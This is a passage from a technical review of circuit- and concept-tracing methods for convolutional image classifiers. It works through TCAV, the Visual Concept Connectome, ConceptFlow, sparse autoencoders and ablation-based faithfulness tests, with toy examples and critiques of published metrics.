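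*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), one of the few recent examples with a convolutional network, shows how a fast estimate can mislead. It applies edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablation, to a six-layer network that compresses and reconstructs small images. The resulting circuit keeps layers 1, 5 and 6, whose scores are between 0.00058 and 0.00089, and excludes layers 2, 3 and 4. If the network is a plain chain of layers, the low scores of the excluded layers can't mean that they are unnecessary, because everything that layer 5 receives has passed through them and removing them would destroy the image.

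*ADAG* (2026) experiments on language models, but two of its ideas would suit image classifiers. First, it keeps each neuron whose attribution exceeds a set fraction of the target's value, so the number of neurons can vary from layer to layer, as Rajaram and colleagues wanted. Second, it computes an attribution profile for each neuron, then clusters the neurons and describes the clusters automatically. Grouping the button neurons by their effects could separate those that support "remote control" from those that support "laptop", even when both are active in the same places.

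## Tracing concepts that are spread across many neurons

Following single neurons or groups of neurons works well if each neuron responds to one thing, but some respond to several. For example, the InceptionV1 neuron that caused trouble for clustering responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons*, it isn't detecting a feature that cats and cars share, as far as anyone can tell.

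### How one neuron joins two cascades

Suppose a neuron $P$ of this kind gets its input from "whiskers" and "headlight", and two later neurons use it:

$$P=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{whiskers}+\text{headlight})$$
$$\text{tabby}=\mathrm{ReLU}(P+\text{fur}-1)$$
$$\text{sports car}=\mathrm{ReLU}(P+\text{wheel}-1)$$

Multiplying the weights gives four routes through $P$, each with a weight of 1. Two make sense, but the other two lead from whiskers to sports cars and from headlights to tabby cats.

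In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the inputs "whiskers" and "fur" are 1 and the other inputs are 0, so "tabby" is 1 and "sports car" is 0. Setting "whiskers" to 0 lowers "tabby" to 0 and doesn't change "sports car", so ablating "whiskers" on this photograph would correctly show no link from whiskers to sports cars.

But suppose the cat is sitting in front of a car and hiding the car's headlights. "Whiskers", "fur" and "wheel" are 1, so "sports car" is also 1, and setting "whiskers" to 0 lowers "sports car" to 0. The network does use the strange route from "whiskers" to "sports car" in this photograph, so a tool that deleted the route because it seemed nonsensical would hide a mistake the network can make.

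*PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits polysemantic neurons into purer features by identifying the circuit relevant to each feature. In the example, this would separate the whiskers circuit from the headlight circuit. When evaluated with CLIP, the method separated features better than methods that use neuron activations. Splitting the neuron makes the graph easier to read, but the network still passes on only one value of $P$.

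### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists reports of vision neurons that respond to unrelated concepts going back to 2016. Its title makes a distinction that matters for tracing. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a cat gives them activations of (2, 1) while a car gives them (1, 2). Both neurons are polysemantic, but no information is lost. If the activations are $x_1$ and $x_2$, then

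$$\text{cat}=\frac{2x_1-x_2}{3},\qquad \text{car}=\frac{2x_2-x_1}{3}$$

recovers the amount of each concept exactly.

Superposition means the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. If a dog gives the same two neurons activations of (1, 1), the formulas incorrectly give a third of a cat and a third of a car. A cat and a car together give (3, 3), but so would a very strong response to a dog. The two activations alone don't contain enough information to distinguish these cases.

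### Concepts as directions

In this example, the pair (2, 1) describes "cat" better than either neuron alone. It is a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space. In a layer with 512 neurons, a concept vector has 512 numbers.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a widely used way of finding such vectors, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, and some random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the concept images. The network doesn't need to have been trained on the concept, because the user can choose the examples after training.

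To find out whether the concept affects a class, TCAV measures how the class score changes when the activations move slightly along the vector. The documentation of Xplique, a software library from DEEL, gives this as

$$S_c(x)=v\cdot\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial f_l(x)}$$

where $v$ is the concept vector, $f_l(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $f_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S_c$ is positive.

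The classifier's vector separates concepts well, but moving along it can differ from adding the concept to an image. A classifier that separates the cat at (2, 1) from the car at (1, 2) has the vector (1, −1), so moving towards "cat" lowers the second neuron's activation, while adding a real cat raises it by 1. If a later neuron depends only on the second neuron, the vector gives the wrong sign for the effect of "cat" on that later neuron.

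### The Visual Concept Connectome

TCAV connects a concept to a class score. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extends it to connect concepts in different layers. VCC finds the concepts automatically from 50 images of one class.

The method starts by dividing each image into segments, working from the last selected layer back to the first. In the last layer, a clustering algorithm groups positions with similar activations. In an image of a tow truck, this might separate the truck from the street. At each step back, the method enlarges each segment's outline to fit the earlier layer and looks for smaller segments inside it, such as a wheel within the truck.

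In ResNet50, the average segment covers 4.2% of the image in the earliest of four layers and 47.9% in the last. Segments from Automatic Concept Explanations, an older method that segments images by colour, cover about 2% of the image for every layer. The growth with depth is sensible, but Kowal and colleagues expected it from the design, because early segments are always pieces of later ones and so can't be larger.

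Next, the method cuts out each segment, blanks everything else, enlarges the segment to the size of an input image and runs it through the network. It averages the layer's activations over all positions to get one vector per segment, then groups the vectors into 25 clusters. It discards clusters with too few images and treats the centre of each remaining cluster as a concept.

Blanking the area around a segment stops the street from influencing a "wheel" concept. Enlarging the segment to fill the image is riskier in early layers. A square segment that covers 4.2% of the image becomes about five times as wide, which would turn fine fur into broad stripes. The concept might then describe neurons that don't respond to the fur in the original photograph.

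Generating a graph took about 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all the layers of a network. Some of the links show different parts combining into a new concept. In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", "wheel on the road" in one layer is linked to "wheels" and "asphalt" in the layer before. In the graph for "church", "roof with sky behind it" is linked to "roof" and "sky". The segmentation contributes to these links, since a segment with a wheel and some road is almost certain to contain smaller segments of each.

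### How the connectome scores a link

To score the link from "wheel" to "car", for example, the method gets a vector for "wheel" by training a classifier to separate wheel segments from random images. It then takes each "car" segment and measures how a small step along this vector changes the distance between the segment's later activations and the centre of the "car" cluster:

$$S(x)=\nabla\big\lVert f_l(f_j(x))-q_l\big\rVert_2\cdot V_j$$

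Here $f_j(x)$ is the earlier layer's activations for segment $x$, $f_l$ computes the later layer from them, $q_l$ is the centre of the later concept, and $V_j$ is the earlier concept's vector. The gradient is with respect to the earlier activations. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's segments for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Suppose the later layer has a single neuron, the "car" cluster has its centre at 5, and a small step along "wheel" always raises the neuron by 0.1:

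| Segment | Activation | Distance from 5 | Distance after the step | Sign of $S$ as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 | Negative |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | Negative |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1.1 | Positive |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 2.1 | Positive |

Kowal and colleagues explain that $S$ should be positive when the step brings the later activations closer to the concept. The printed equation gives the opposite sign, because the gradient of a distance is positive in directions that increase the distance. The pseudocode in their appendix also lacks the minus sign needed to correct this, and it counts a segment only when $S$ is above 1, whereas the main text uses a threshold of 0.

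The sign convention probably came from TCAV's code. A question on the PyTorch forum, *Gradient of activation arrays*, quotes a function whose gradient points towards a lower class probability, so it counts negative products. If the connectome's code does the same with distances, its graphs have the intended meaning and only the paper is wrong. If the code follows the printed equation, a link of 0.8 should be 0.2.

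The example also shows a more basic problem with measuring distance from a centre. "Wheel" raises the "car" neuron's activation for every segment, but the link's strength is 0.5 with either sign, the same as for a vector with no consistent effect. This is because segments 3 and 4 already activate the neuron more than average, so a further increase moves them away from the average.

The same thing happens with many neurons. Let $r_x$ be the difference between a segment's later activations and the centre, and let $\Delta$ be the change that the step produces. The segment moves closer if $r_x\cdot\Delta$ is negative. The centre is the average of the segments, so the differences $r_x$ add up to zero. If $\Delta$ is the same for every segment, then

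$$\sum_x r_x\cdot\Delta=\Big(\sum_x r_x\Big)\cdot\Delta=0$$

If the step changes any of the distances, some segments must move closer and others further away. The share can still differ from one half if the cluster is lopsided or the effect varies between segments, but the link isn't supposed to measure either of these.

This derivation fits the published averages, though it is not a published criticism. In ResNet50, the links leaving the first three selected layers have average strengths of 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48, while the links from the fourth layer to the class score average 0.92. Kowal and colleagues score those last links with ordinary TCAV, which has no centre to overshoot. A better score for links between layers would measure whether the step makes the later activations easier to distinguish from those of random images.

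Counting signs also ignores the size of an effect. A concept that brings all 50 segments closer by 0.01 has a link strength of 1, while one that brings 40 of them closer by 5 and pushes the other ten away by 0.01 has a link strength of only 0.8. Captum's software tutorial *TCAV Image* notes that one can combine the sizes instead.

The neutral value is 0.5, so a strength of 0.1 would mean that the earlier concept usually inhibits the later one. But the graphs draw links with low strength as faint lines, which makes a consistent inhibitor look almost unconnected.

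Kowal and colleagues repeat each test with 20 sets of random images and remove links whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. They use a 5% significance level for each link and mention no correction for testing many links. With ten concepts in one layer and eight in the next, about four of the 80 possible links would be kept even if none were real.

### Testing the connectome's concepts and paths

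To check the concepts, Kowal and colleagues suppressed them while the network classified images from 50 ImageNet classes. They chose one random concept in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations:

$$z'=z-\epsilon\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert_2}$$

A larger $\epsilon$ means stronger suppression. In every network, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions.

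Random directions may be too weak a baseline. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so a concept's centre has no negative values, and subtracting it lowers many active neurons. Subtracting a random direction with both positive and negative values raises about as many neurons as it lowers. Even subtracting the average activations of unrelated photographs might do more damage than subtracting a random direction. Subtracting concepts found for other classes would be a better comparison.

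To check the links, they averaged the link strengths along every path from a concept to the class score, then averaged the results across paths. They also ran the concept's segments through the network and added up the scores for the class. Concepts with stronger paths on average tended to have higher totals in VGG-16, a vision transformer and four other models.

This is weak evidence for the links between hidden layers. Segments from late layers cover more of the image, so they probably have higher class scores. In ResNet50, the last links are also much stronger than the others. Depth alone could therefore produce a correlation if the comparison mixes concepts from different layers. The totals also depend on how many segments a concept has. For example, 100 segments with a score of 2 each add up to 200, while 20 segments with a score of 8 each add up to 160.

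Averaging along a path can also make the path look strong when one of its links is not. For example, link strengths of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67, although 0 is the most negative strength a link can have. Comparing concepts within one layer, and using the average class score instead of the total, would remove two of these problems. Testing a link directly would require suppressing the earlier concept and measuring the effect on the later one.

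### A tricycle classified as a rickshaw

Kowal and colleagues used the connectome to investigate why ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. They built one graph for each class, divided the photograph into segments, and matched each segment to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, while the background and a collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer to the fourth. Overall, most segments were closer to rickshaw concepts.

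They conclude that the hood and background may have caused the error, which is plausible because rickshaws often have hoods. In a similar case, ResNet50 classified a church as a vault. The door matched a church concept, but the area around it matched vault concepts.

Neither example includes an attempt to correct the error by suppressing the suspected concept, as Cao and colleagues did for images misclassified as bees. It would be easy to subtract the "hood" direction and check whether the prediction changes to "tricycle". The matching may also favour the graph with more concepts, because each segment has more chances of a close match.

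### ConceptFlow

The connectome finds unnamed concepts, which people then have to label. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) start with a list of named concepts and assign them to individual neurons. They labelled two small datasets for this purpose. The first contains handwritten digits, which a three-layer network classifies as even or odd, and has 21 concepts ranging from strokes and corners to whole digits. The second contains images of animals, which a five-layer network classifies as carnivores or herbivores, and has 49 concepts ranging from colours to species.

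To assign concepts to a neuron, Mu and colleagues generate a "learning image", a picture that highlights the patterns the neuron has learned. They lay this image over a photograph and run the result through the whole convolutional network. A module that replaces the usual final classifier then compares each patch of the last activation maps with a learned vector for each concept. The module turns these comparisons into attention scores that add up to 1 and averages the scores over the patches. Two neurons can get different scores for the same photograph because their learning images differ.

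For a neuron in the first layer, these scores depend on how all the layers process an altered photograph. A neuron that only detects corners can therefore get a high score for "digit 7" if later layers use corners as evidence for a 7. This makes it hard to tell where in the network the concept first appears.

Mu and colleagues link two neurons in successive layers by comparing the neurons' scores over many images. Using only each neuron's highest-scoring concepts, they calculate the Spearman correlation for every pair of concepts, which measures whether two sets of scores have similar rankings. A pair counts as a flow if the absolute value of its correlation is above a chosen threshold, so a correlation of −0.8 is treated the same as 0.8.

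They also turn the correlations into a transition matrix by dividing each row by its sum. If $P_{ij}$ is the absolute correlation between concept $i$ in the earlier neuron and concept $j$ in the later one, the matrix has the entries

$$T_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}+\epsilon}{\sum_t(P_{it}+\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose "corner" has correlations of 0.8 with "digit 7" and 0.2 with "digit 4". Its transition probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2. Correlations of 0.08 and 0.02 would give nearly the same probabilities, so the matrix hides whether "corner" is strongly related to anything in the next neuron.

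Another problem is that taking absolute values makes negative correlations count as flows. The attention scores add up to 1, so when one concept's score rises, others must fall. An image of a 7 may raise the score for "digit 7" in one neuron and lower the score for "digit 4" in the next. This gives a negative correlation, which the absolute value turns into a flow from "digit 7" to "digit 4".

Mu and colleagues multiply the matrices to describe routes through several layers, as if concepts moved between neurons with fixed probabilities. Correlations don't combine this way. If A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from about −0.02 to 1. The matrices also don't use the weights between neurons, so they have the same weakness as other links based on co-activation.

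Some of the resulting routes are plausible. For example, "vertical stroke" and "curve" lead to "cornered shape", which leads to "digit 7". Brightening the corner in an image of a 7 raised the scores for "cornered shape" and "digit 7", and masking a seal in a photograph lowered the score for "seal". These checks support the attention scores but not the links between concepts.

### What happens when ConceptFlow's links are cut

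Mu and colleagues tested the links by setting the weights between linked neurons to zero. In the digit network, cutting about 30% of the connections reduced accuracy from 99.6% to around 50%, no better than guessing. Cutting connections that ConceptFlow did not select was much less harmful. Accuracy was still around 60% after they removed nearly 95% of those connections. This is good evidence that the selected connections matter more than the rest.

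The comparison with L1 pruning is less informative because L1 pruning is meant to preserve accuracy. It shrinks a network by removing connections according to the size of their weights, usually the smallest first. Removing the largest weights, or random connections with weights of similar size, would have been a harder test for ConceptFlow.

In the animal network, cutting ConceptFlow's links lowered accuracy to about 40%, while the other two methods lowered it to about 60%. The two classes are split 60 to 40, so a network that gives the same answer for every image scores 60% if it always chooses the more common class and 40% if it always chooses the other. Both results are consistent with a network that has stopped distinguishing the animals. Mu and colleagues consider 40% worse than random guessing and take it as a sign that they had disrupted essential semantic structures. Reporting accuracy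 separately for each class would show whether the network was giving the same answer for every image.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds concept vectors without named concepts, example images for each concept or a chosen class. It approximates a layer's activations $x$ at one position as a sum of directions:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active it is. Training penalises approximation errors and high feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most features inactive.

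In the earlier two-neuron example, suppose an autoencoder has the directions (2, 1) for "cat", (1, 2) for "car" and (1, 1) for "dog". Ideally, it would describe the activations (2, 1) as one cat. But the photograph with a cat and a car gives (3, 3), which could also be three times "dog". If the penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the length of its direction, the total is $2\sqrt5\approx4.47$ for the cat and car and $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$ for the dog, so the wrong description gets a slightly lower penalty. An autoencoder can separate concepts in superposition only to the extent that they rarely appear together.

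Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The training used 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs. Gorton labeled features by looking at images from ten levels of activation rather than only the top images, so the labels are less likely to fit only the strongest responses.

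The best results are for curves. None of the curve detector neurons in mixed3b respond to certain orientations. The autoencoder found features that respond to several of these orientations, and tests with synthetic curves confirmed which ones. Tracing only individual neurons would miss these concepts.

The autoencoder formed other features by splitting individual neurons. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder seems to split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Neuron 359 in the same layer responds to curves in two very different orientations, and it split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both.

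Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on activity. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of concepts depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and does not claim to have tested the features systematically. Its main autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b each covered only one of the module's parallel branches, because Gorton assumed that a concept would usually stay within one branch. Later experiments on all the branches of mixed3b suggested that many features spread across them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the 5×5 branch, so autoencoders trained on a single branch miss some features.

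### Linking sparse features across layers

Once a layer has feature directions, linking them to later neurons takes little extra mathematics. A convolution adds up weighted inputs, so a feature has a kernel slice of its own:

$$w_{d\to j}(p)=\sum_i d_i\,w_{ij}(p)$$

In this formula, $d_i$ is the component of the feature's direction $d$ along neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}(p)$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$ at offset $p$. Suppose the later neuron has weights of 1 and −1.5 from the two neurons that each respond to both cats and cars. The "cat" direction, (2, 1), contributes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while the "car" direction, (1, 2), contributes 1 − 3 = −2. Cats therefore excite the later neuron and cars inhibit it, which is hard to see from either weight alone.

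The path to a feature in the next layer passes through that layer's ReLU and the autoencoder, so a weight again describes only part of what happens for a particular image. Any part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce can still affect later layers, but a graph of features won't show it.

Research that connects features across layers of convolutional networks is still at an early stage. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active to show examples of cross-layer superposition. In these cases a concept is spread over more than one layer, so a vector from a single layer would capture only part of it. The paper says that understanding the whole network still requires automated labelling and dashboards that show all the features together.

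Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present ViSAE, a set of tools for tracing circuits of concepts through vision transformers. It includes 64,000 test images and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts. They report that editing concepts raised accuracy by 48.2% for the worst-performing group in WaterBirds, a dataset in which the background is often a misleading clue to the kind of bird. The improvement suggests that the edited concepts affect predictions, but the experiment doesn't test each link in a circuit.

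### Which neurons carry a concept

Mu and colleagues object that most concept-based methods ignore the roles of individual neurons. A researcher may know that "wheel" is a direction in a layer with 512 neurons and still not know which neurons to examine or remove. A circuit made of neurons at least identifies specific parts of the network.

The concept vector gives every neuron a weight, but these weights can mislead when neurons are redundant. If two neurons always have the same activation, a classifier can detect the concept by giving one a weight of 1 and the other 0, or by giving both 0.5. The predictions are identical, but the first set of weights makes one neuron look irrelevant.

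Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, deal with this using Shapley values, the idea behind the Shapley–Shubik method. They find the positions in a layer's activation maps that matter most for a concept and train a linear classifier to recognise the activations there. They then pick random subsets of neurons, replace the activations of the rest with random values, and retrain the classifier. A neuron gets a high score if adding it to such subsets changes the classifier's output a lot. Two identical neurons would get the same score on average.

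Wang and colleagues used this to find the ten most important neurons for each concept in a late layer of VGG-19. Neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the network's training labels included only specific categories such as "husky". So researchers can trace a concept vector back to individual neurons, and the same neuron can help represent several related concepts.

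The scores describe the classifier that Wang and colleagues trained, which might use information that the network's later layers ignore. One could test this by removing the ten highest-scoring neurons for "mammal" and checking whether later mammal concepts become weaker.

A concept vector can also mix unrelated concepts, which is the problem it was meant to solve. In VGG-19, "bird" and "car" share some neurons, and the classifier for "bird" responds to the wheels of cars. A trace that starts from the "bird" vector could still lead to cars, just as a trace through a single polysemantic neuron can lead from whiskers to sports cars.

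## Testing whether a traced cascade is faithful to the network

A trace from "dog face" in mixed4c to "furry dog face" in mixed4e is correct only if the network uses the first group of neurons to compute the second. Testing this requires changing the "dog face" neurons and measuring what happens to the "furry dog face" neurons. Park and colleagues measured whether people agree about what a neuron group shows, but neither that agreement nor the diagram is enough to show that one group feeds the other.

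### Removing the traced neurons, and keeping only them

A researcher can test whether the traced neurons are necessary by ablating them and checking whether the later concept disappears. To test whether they are sufficient, the researcher instead ablates the rest of their layer and checks whether the later concept survives.

Both results fit on one scale. Let $m$ be the average activation of "furry dog face" on photographs of dogs. If only the neurons in a set $K$ keep their normal activations, the score is

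$$\text{score}(K)=\frac{m(K)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the value in the whole network and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when the entire layer is ablated. Suppose these are 10 and 2. If keeping only the "dog face" group gives 8, its score is 6/8, or 0.75. If ablating only that group gives 5, the rest of the layer has a score of 3/8, or about 0.38. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this scale and calls the two results faithfulness and completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

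These numbers are hard to interpret without a control, because ablating any 30 neurons disturbs the later layers. Part of the fall from 10 to 5 may therefore be unrelated to dog faces. Keeping any 30 neurons may also preserve some of the later activation, especially if many different inputs can produce it. Repeating both tests with random sets of 30 neurons from the same layer shows how much of each result comes from the number of neurons alone. If a trace covers several layers, each random set needs as many neurons in each layer as the trace has there. Cao and colleagues ran both tests with random sets of equal size, whereas *Granular Concept Circuits* reports no test that keeps only the circuits.

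The choice of what to measure matters as much as the control. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored neurons by how selectively they responded to one class, then ablated them. Highly selective neurons were no more important to the network's overall performance than unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they were less important on average (selectivity and importance had a correlation of −0.43). This result seems to undermine any trace built from neurons with clear labels.

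Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a specialised neuron's importance. If ablating a neuron makes a classifier fail on every beagle, its accuracy over 1,000 equally common classes falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the effect on each class separately and compared it with the effect of ablating random directions, obtained by rotating the layer's activation space. Ablating single neurons affected particular classes more than ablating random directions did, but had only a slightly larger effect on overall accuracy. For a cascade, it is best to measure the later concept itself, along with an unrelated concept such as "wheel" that should hardly change.

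### Two toy cases

Suppose a later neuron's activation is $y=\min(1,a+b)$ and both inputs are 1. Ablating either input alone leaves $y$ at 1, so testing them one at a time fails to detect either one's contribution. The duplicate "dog face" neurons behaved this way.

If $y=\max(0,a+b-1)$ and both inputs are again 1, ablating either input lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. Each input therefore gets credit for the whole output, and the credits add up to 2.

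Ablating both inputs, then restoring one and measuring how much $y$ rises, gives the opposite result. The table includes a plain sum for comparison.

| Later neuron | Both active | One active | Neither active | Fall when one is removed | Rise when one is restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,a+b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\max(0,a+b-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a+b$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

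Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that removing inputs finds all of an AND gate but only part of an OR gate, and that restoring inputs does the reverse. Both methods find ADDER gates. They therefore search in both directions and compare the results. Links found only by removing inputs belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring inputs belong to OR gates, and those found both ways belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need comparable cutoffs, or some ADDER links will be misclassified.

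The toy cases also show that a trace can pass either test while leaving out half of the mechanism, so one test isn't enough. A trace with only one input of the OR gate passes the sufficiency test, because that input alone keeps $y$ at 1. For the AND gate, a trace with only one input passes the necessity test, because ablating that input removes $y$ completely.

Many automatic methods go through the inputs one by one and remove those that seem not to matter. With the OR gate, such a method would remove $a$ without any loss and then have to keep $b$. If it started with $b$, it would keep $a$ instead. Two runs could therefore produce different circuits for the same concept, and both would pass the sufficiency test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups in a language model by comparing component scores in the intact model with scores after other components are removed.

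### What to put in place of the missing activations

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and the measured effect depends on that value. Suppose the neuron's activation is $x$ and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$. In a photograph where $x$ is 5, the later neuron's activation is 2. Replacing $x$ with 0 removes all of this activation. Replacing it with its average over many photographs, say 4, removes half. Replacing it with its value in another photograph, say 4.5, removes a quarter.

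*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a neuron's activation with an average, or with its value on another input, deletes only the information that varies across the inputs used. The choice of photographs therefore determines what the ablation tests. Replacing the "dog face" neurons with their average over photographs of dogs removes what distinguishes one dog from another but keeps a typical dog face. Using their average over all of ImageNet removes most of the dog face as well.

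Zero is easier to justify as a neutral ablation value in a convolutional network than in a language model, because ReLU already makes many neurons inactive at most positions. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the average in image classifiers and found that the average did more damage. This may be because an average can add a concept that isn't there. If a "wheel" neuron is at 0 in nine photographs out of ten and at 10 in the other, its average is 1. Ablating it with the average raises it from 0 to 1 in a photograph of a dog, as if a wheel were faintly present, while ablating it with zero changes nothing. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the median instead, which would be 0 for this neuron.

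Sufficiency tests can be even more sensitive to the choice of replacement values, because they replace nearly everything. In language models, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that keeping only the circuit preserved 33% of predictions when everything else was set to zero, but 3% when the rest was given values from another input. Setting the rest to zero can make the circuit seem better than it is, because it also deletes the evidence against the prediction.

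Replacing values with zero doesn't always help, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of larger language models to below 0.4%, while replacing them with the average preserved much more of it. One of the paper's findings was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values came from other inputs, but not in any model when they were averages, and it vanished when they were zeros. A link that appears with only one kind of replacement is therefore weak evidence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model least.

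For images, the most natural source of replacement activations may be the same photograph without the object. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use photographs in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. They keep a circuit's activations from the original photograph and take all the others from the edited one. They study vision transformers, but the same procedure would work for a convolutional network. It keeps the network close to its normal state but hides any use of the background. If a network relies on green leaves to recognise bees, the neurons that detect leaves have much the same activations in both photographs, because the leaves appear in both, and these neurons can drop out of the circuit unnoticed.

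### When a circuit does better than its network

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ran a sufficiency test on ResNet-101, a convolutional network. For each of 100 classes, they found the neurons most relevant to that class at the outputs of four blocks and set all the others there to zero. The table gives the network's accuracy on photographs of the class whose neurons were kept.

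| Photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuit for ImageNet contains about a third of the neurons. Its higher accuracy is not a sign of faithfulness to the network, because the network misclassifies many of these photographs. Anani and colleagues treat the accuracy as a sign that the circuit captures the concept better, but removing neurons for a competing class can also raise accuracy. If the evidence for "crocodile" in a photograph is 6 and the evidence for "log" is 7, the network outputs "log". Setting the "log" neurons to zero changes the output to "crocodile" but does not show how the network recognises crocodiles.

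A network that answered "crocodile" to every photograph would score 100% on this test. The high score on ImageNet-O suggests that the reduced networks readily give their class's name to other things, since Anani and colleagues describe its pictures as showing objects outside ImageNet's classes. The ImageNet test also used the same 50 photographs per class that were used to find the circuit. A better test would use new photographs from all the classes and measure how often the reduced network gives the same answer as the whole network, including when the whole network is wrong.

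The certification addresses a different problem, which is that swapping a few of the photographs used to find a circuit can change the circuit. Anani and colleagues repeated the search 1,000 times, dropping each photograph with 60% probability, and kept only the neurons selected in nearly every run. This guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that changing any one photograph would not change the certified choices.

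Stability is useful evidence, but requiring it can exclude neurons that the network uses. For the class "digital watch", many of the neurons that failed certification respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call such cues spurious, but if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful trace has to include them, just as Summit's graph for tench included the hands holding the fish.

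### Networks with random weights

A tracing method can produce a tidy graph even from a network that has learned nothing. In InceptionV1 with random weights, for example, a high-contrast photograph might be a top image for many neurons in every layer, so some neurons would form groups and some groups would have co-activation links. In a ResNet with random weights, skip connections would tend to give same-numbered neurons in successive blocks similar top images. Links in a trained network should therefore score clearly higher than links in the same network with random weights, where the method has no learned concepts to trace.

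NeuroCartography's concept cascade would fail a milder version of this test, because shuffling the weights within each kernel slice doesn't change the cascade except near the borders. If a method gives the same result for a working network and a scrambled one, that result can't describe how the working network recognises dogs.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, includes experiments on reset networks. The main tests of NeurFlow and *Granular Concept Circuits* instead compare the chosen neurons with random neurons in a trained network. This control tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others, but not whether the method would find an equally convincing cascade in a network without concepts. For networks with random weights, comparing link scores makes more sense than comparing accuracy, because an untrained classifier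 has almost no accuracy to lose.

Another control is a network trained on photographs with shuffled labels. Its classes don't correspond to anything visible, so it has to memorise the answers. Morcos and colleagues found that ablating neurons reduced accuracy faster in such networks than in networks trained on the true labels. A large drop in accuracy after ablation therefore shows that a network depends on the ablated neurons, but not that those neurons detect a concept anyone could name.

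### Labels based on extremes

A cascade can pass all of these tests even if its labels are wrong. If the "dog face" neurons respond to fur, ablating them may still lower the activation of the "furry dog face" neurons, which would support the link without revealing the wrong label. Most labels come from the images that activate a neuron most strongly or from images optimised to activate it, and both show only the high end of the neuron's activation range.

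Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how misleading optimised images can be. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 whose output neuron, $A$, responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when someone optimises an image for it. The circuit uses an existing feather neuron $F$, an existing doughnut neuron $D$, and a classifier $E$ that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. With a very large constant $k$, one way to write it is

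$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so $B$ is 0 and $A$ equals $F$. For an optimised image, $E=0$, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

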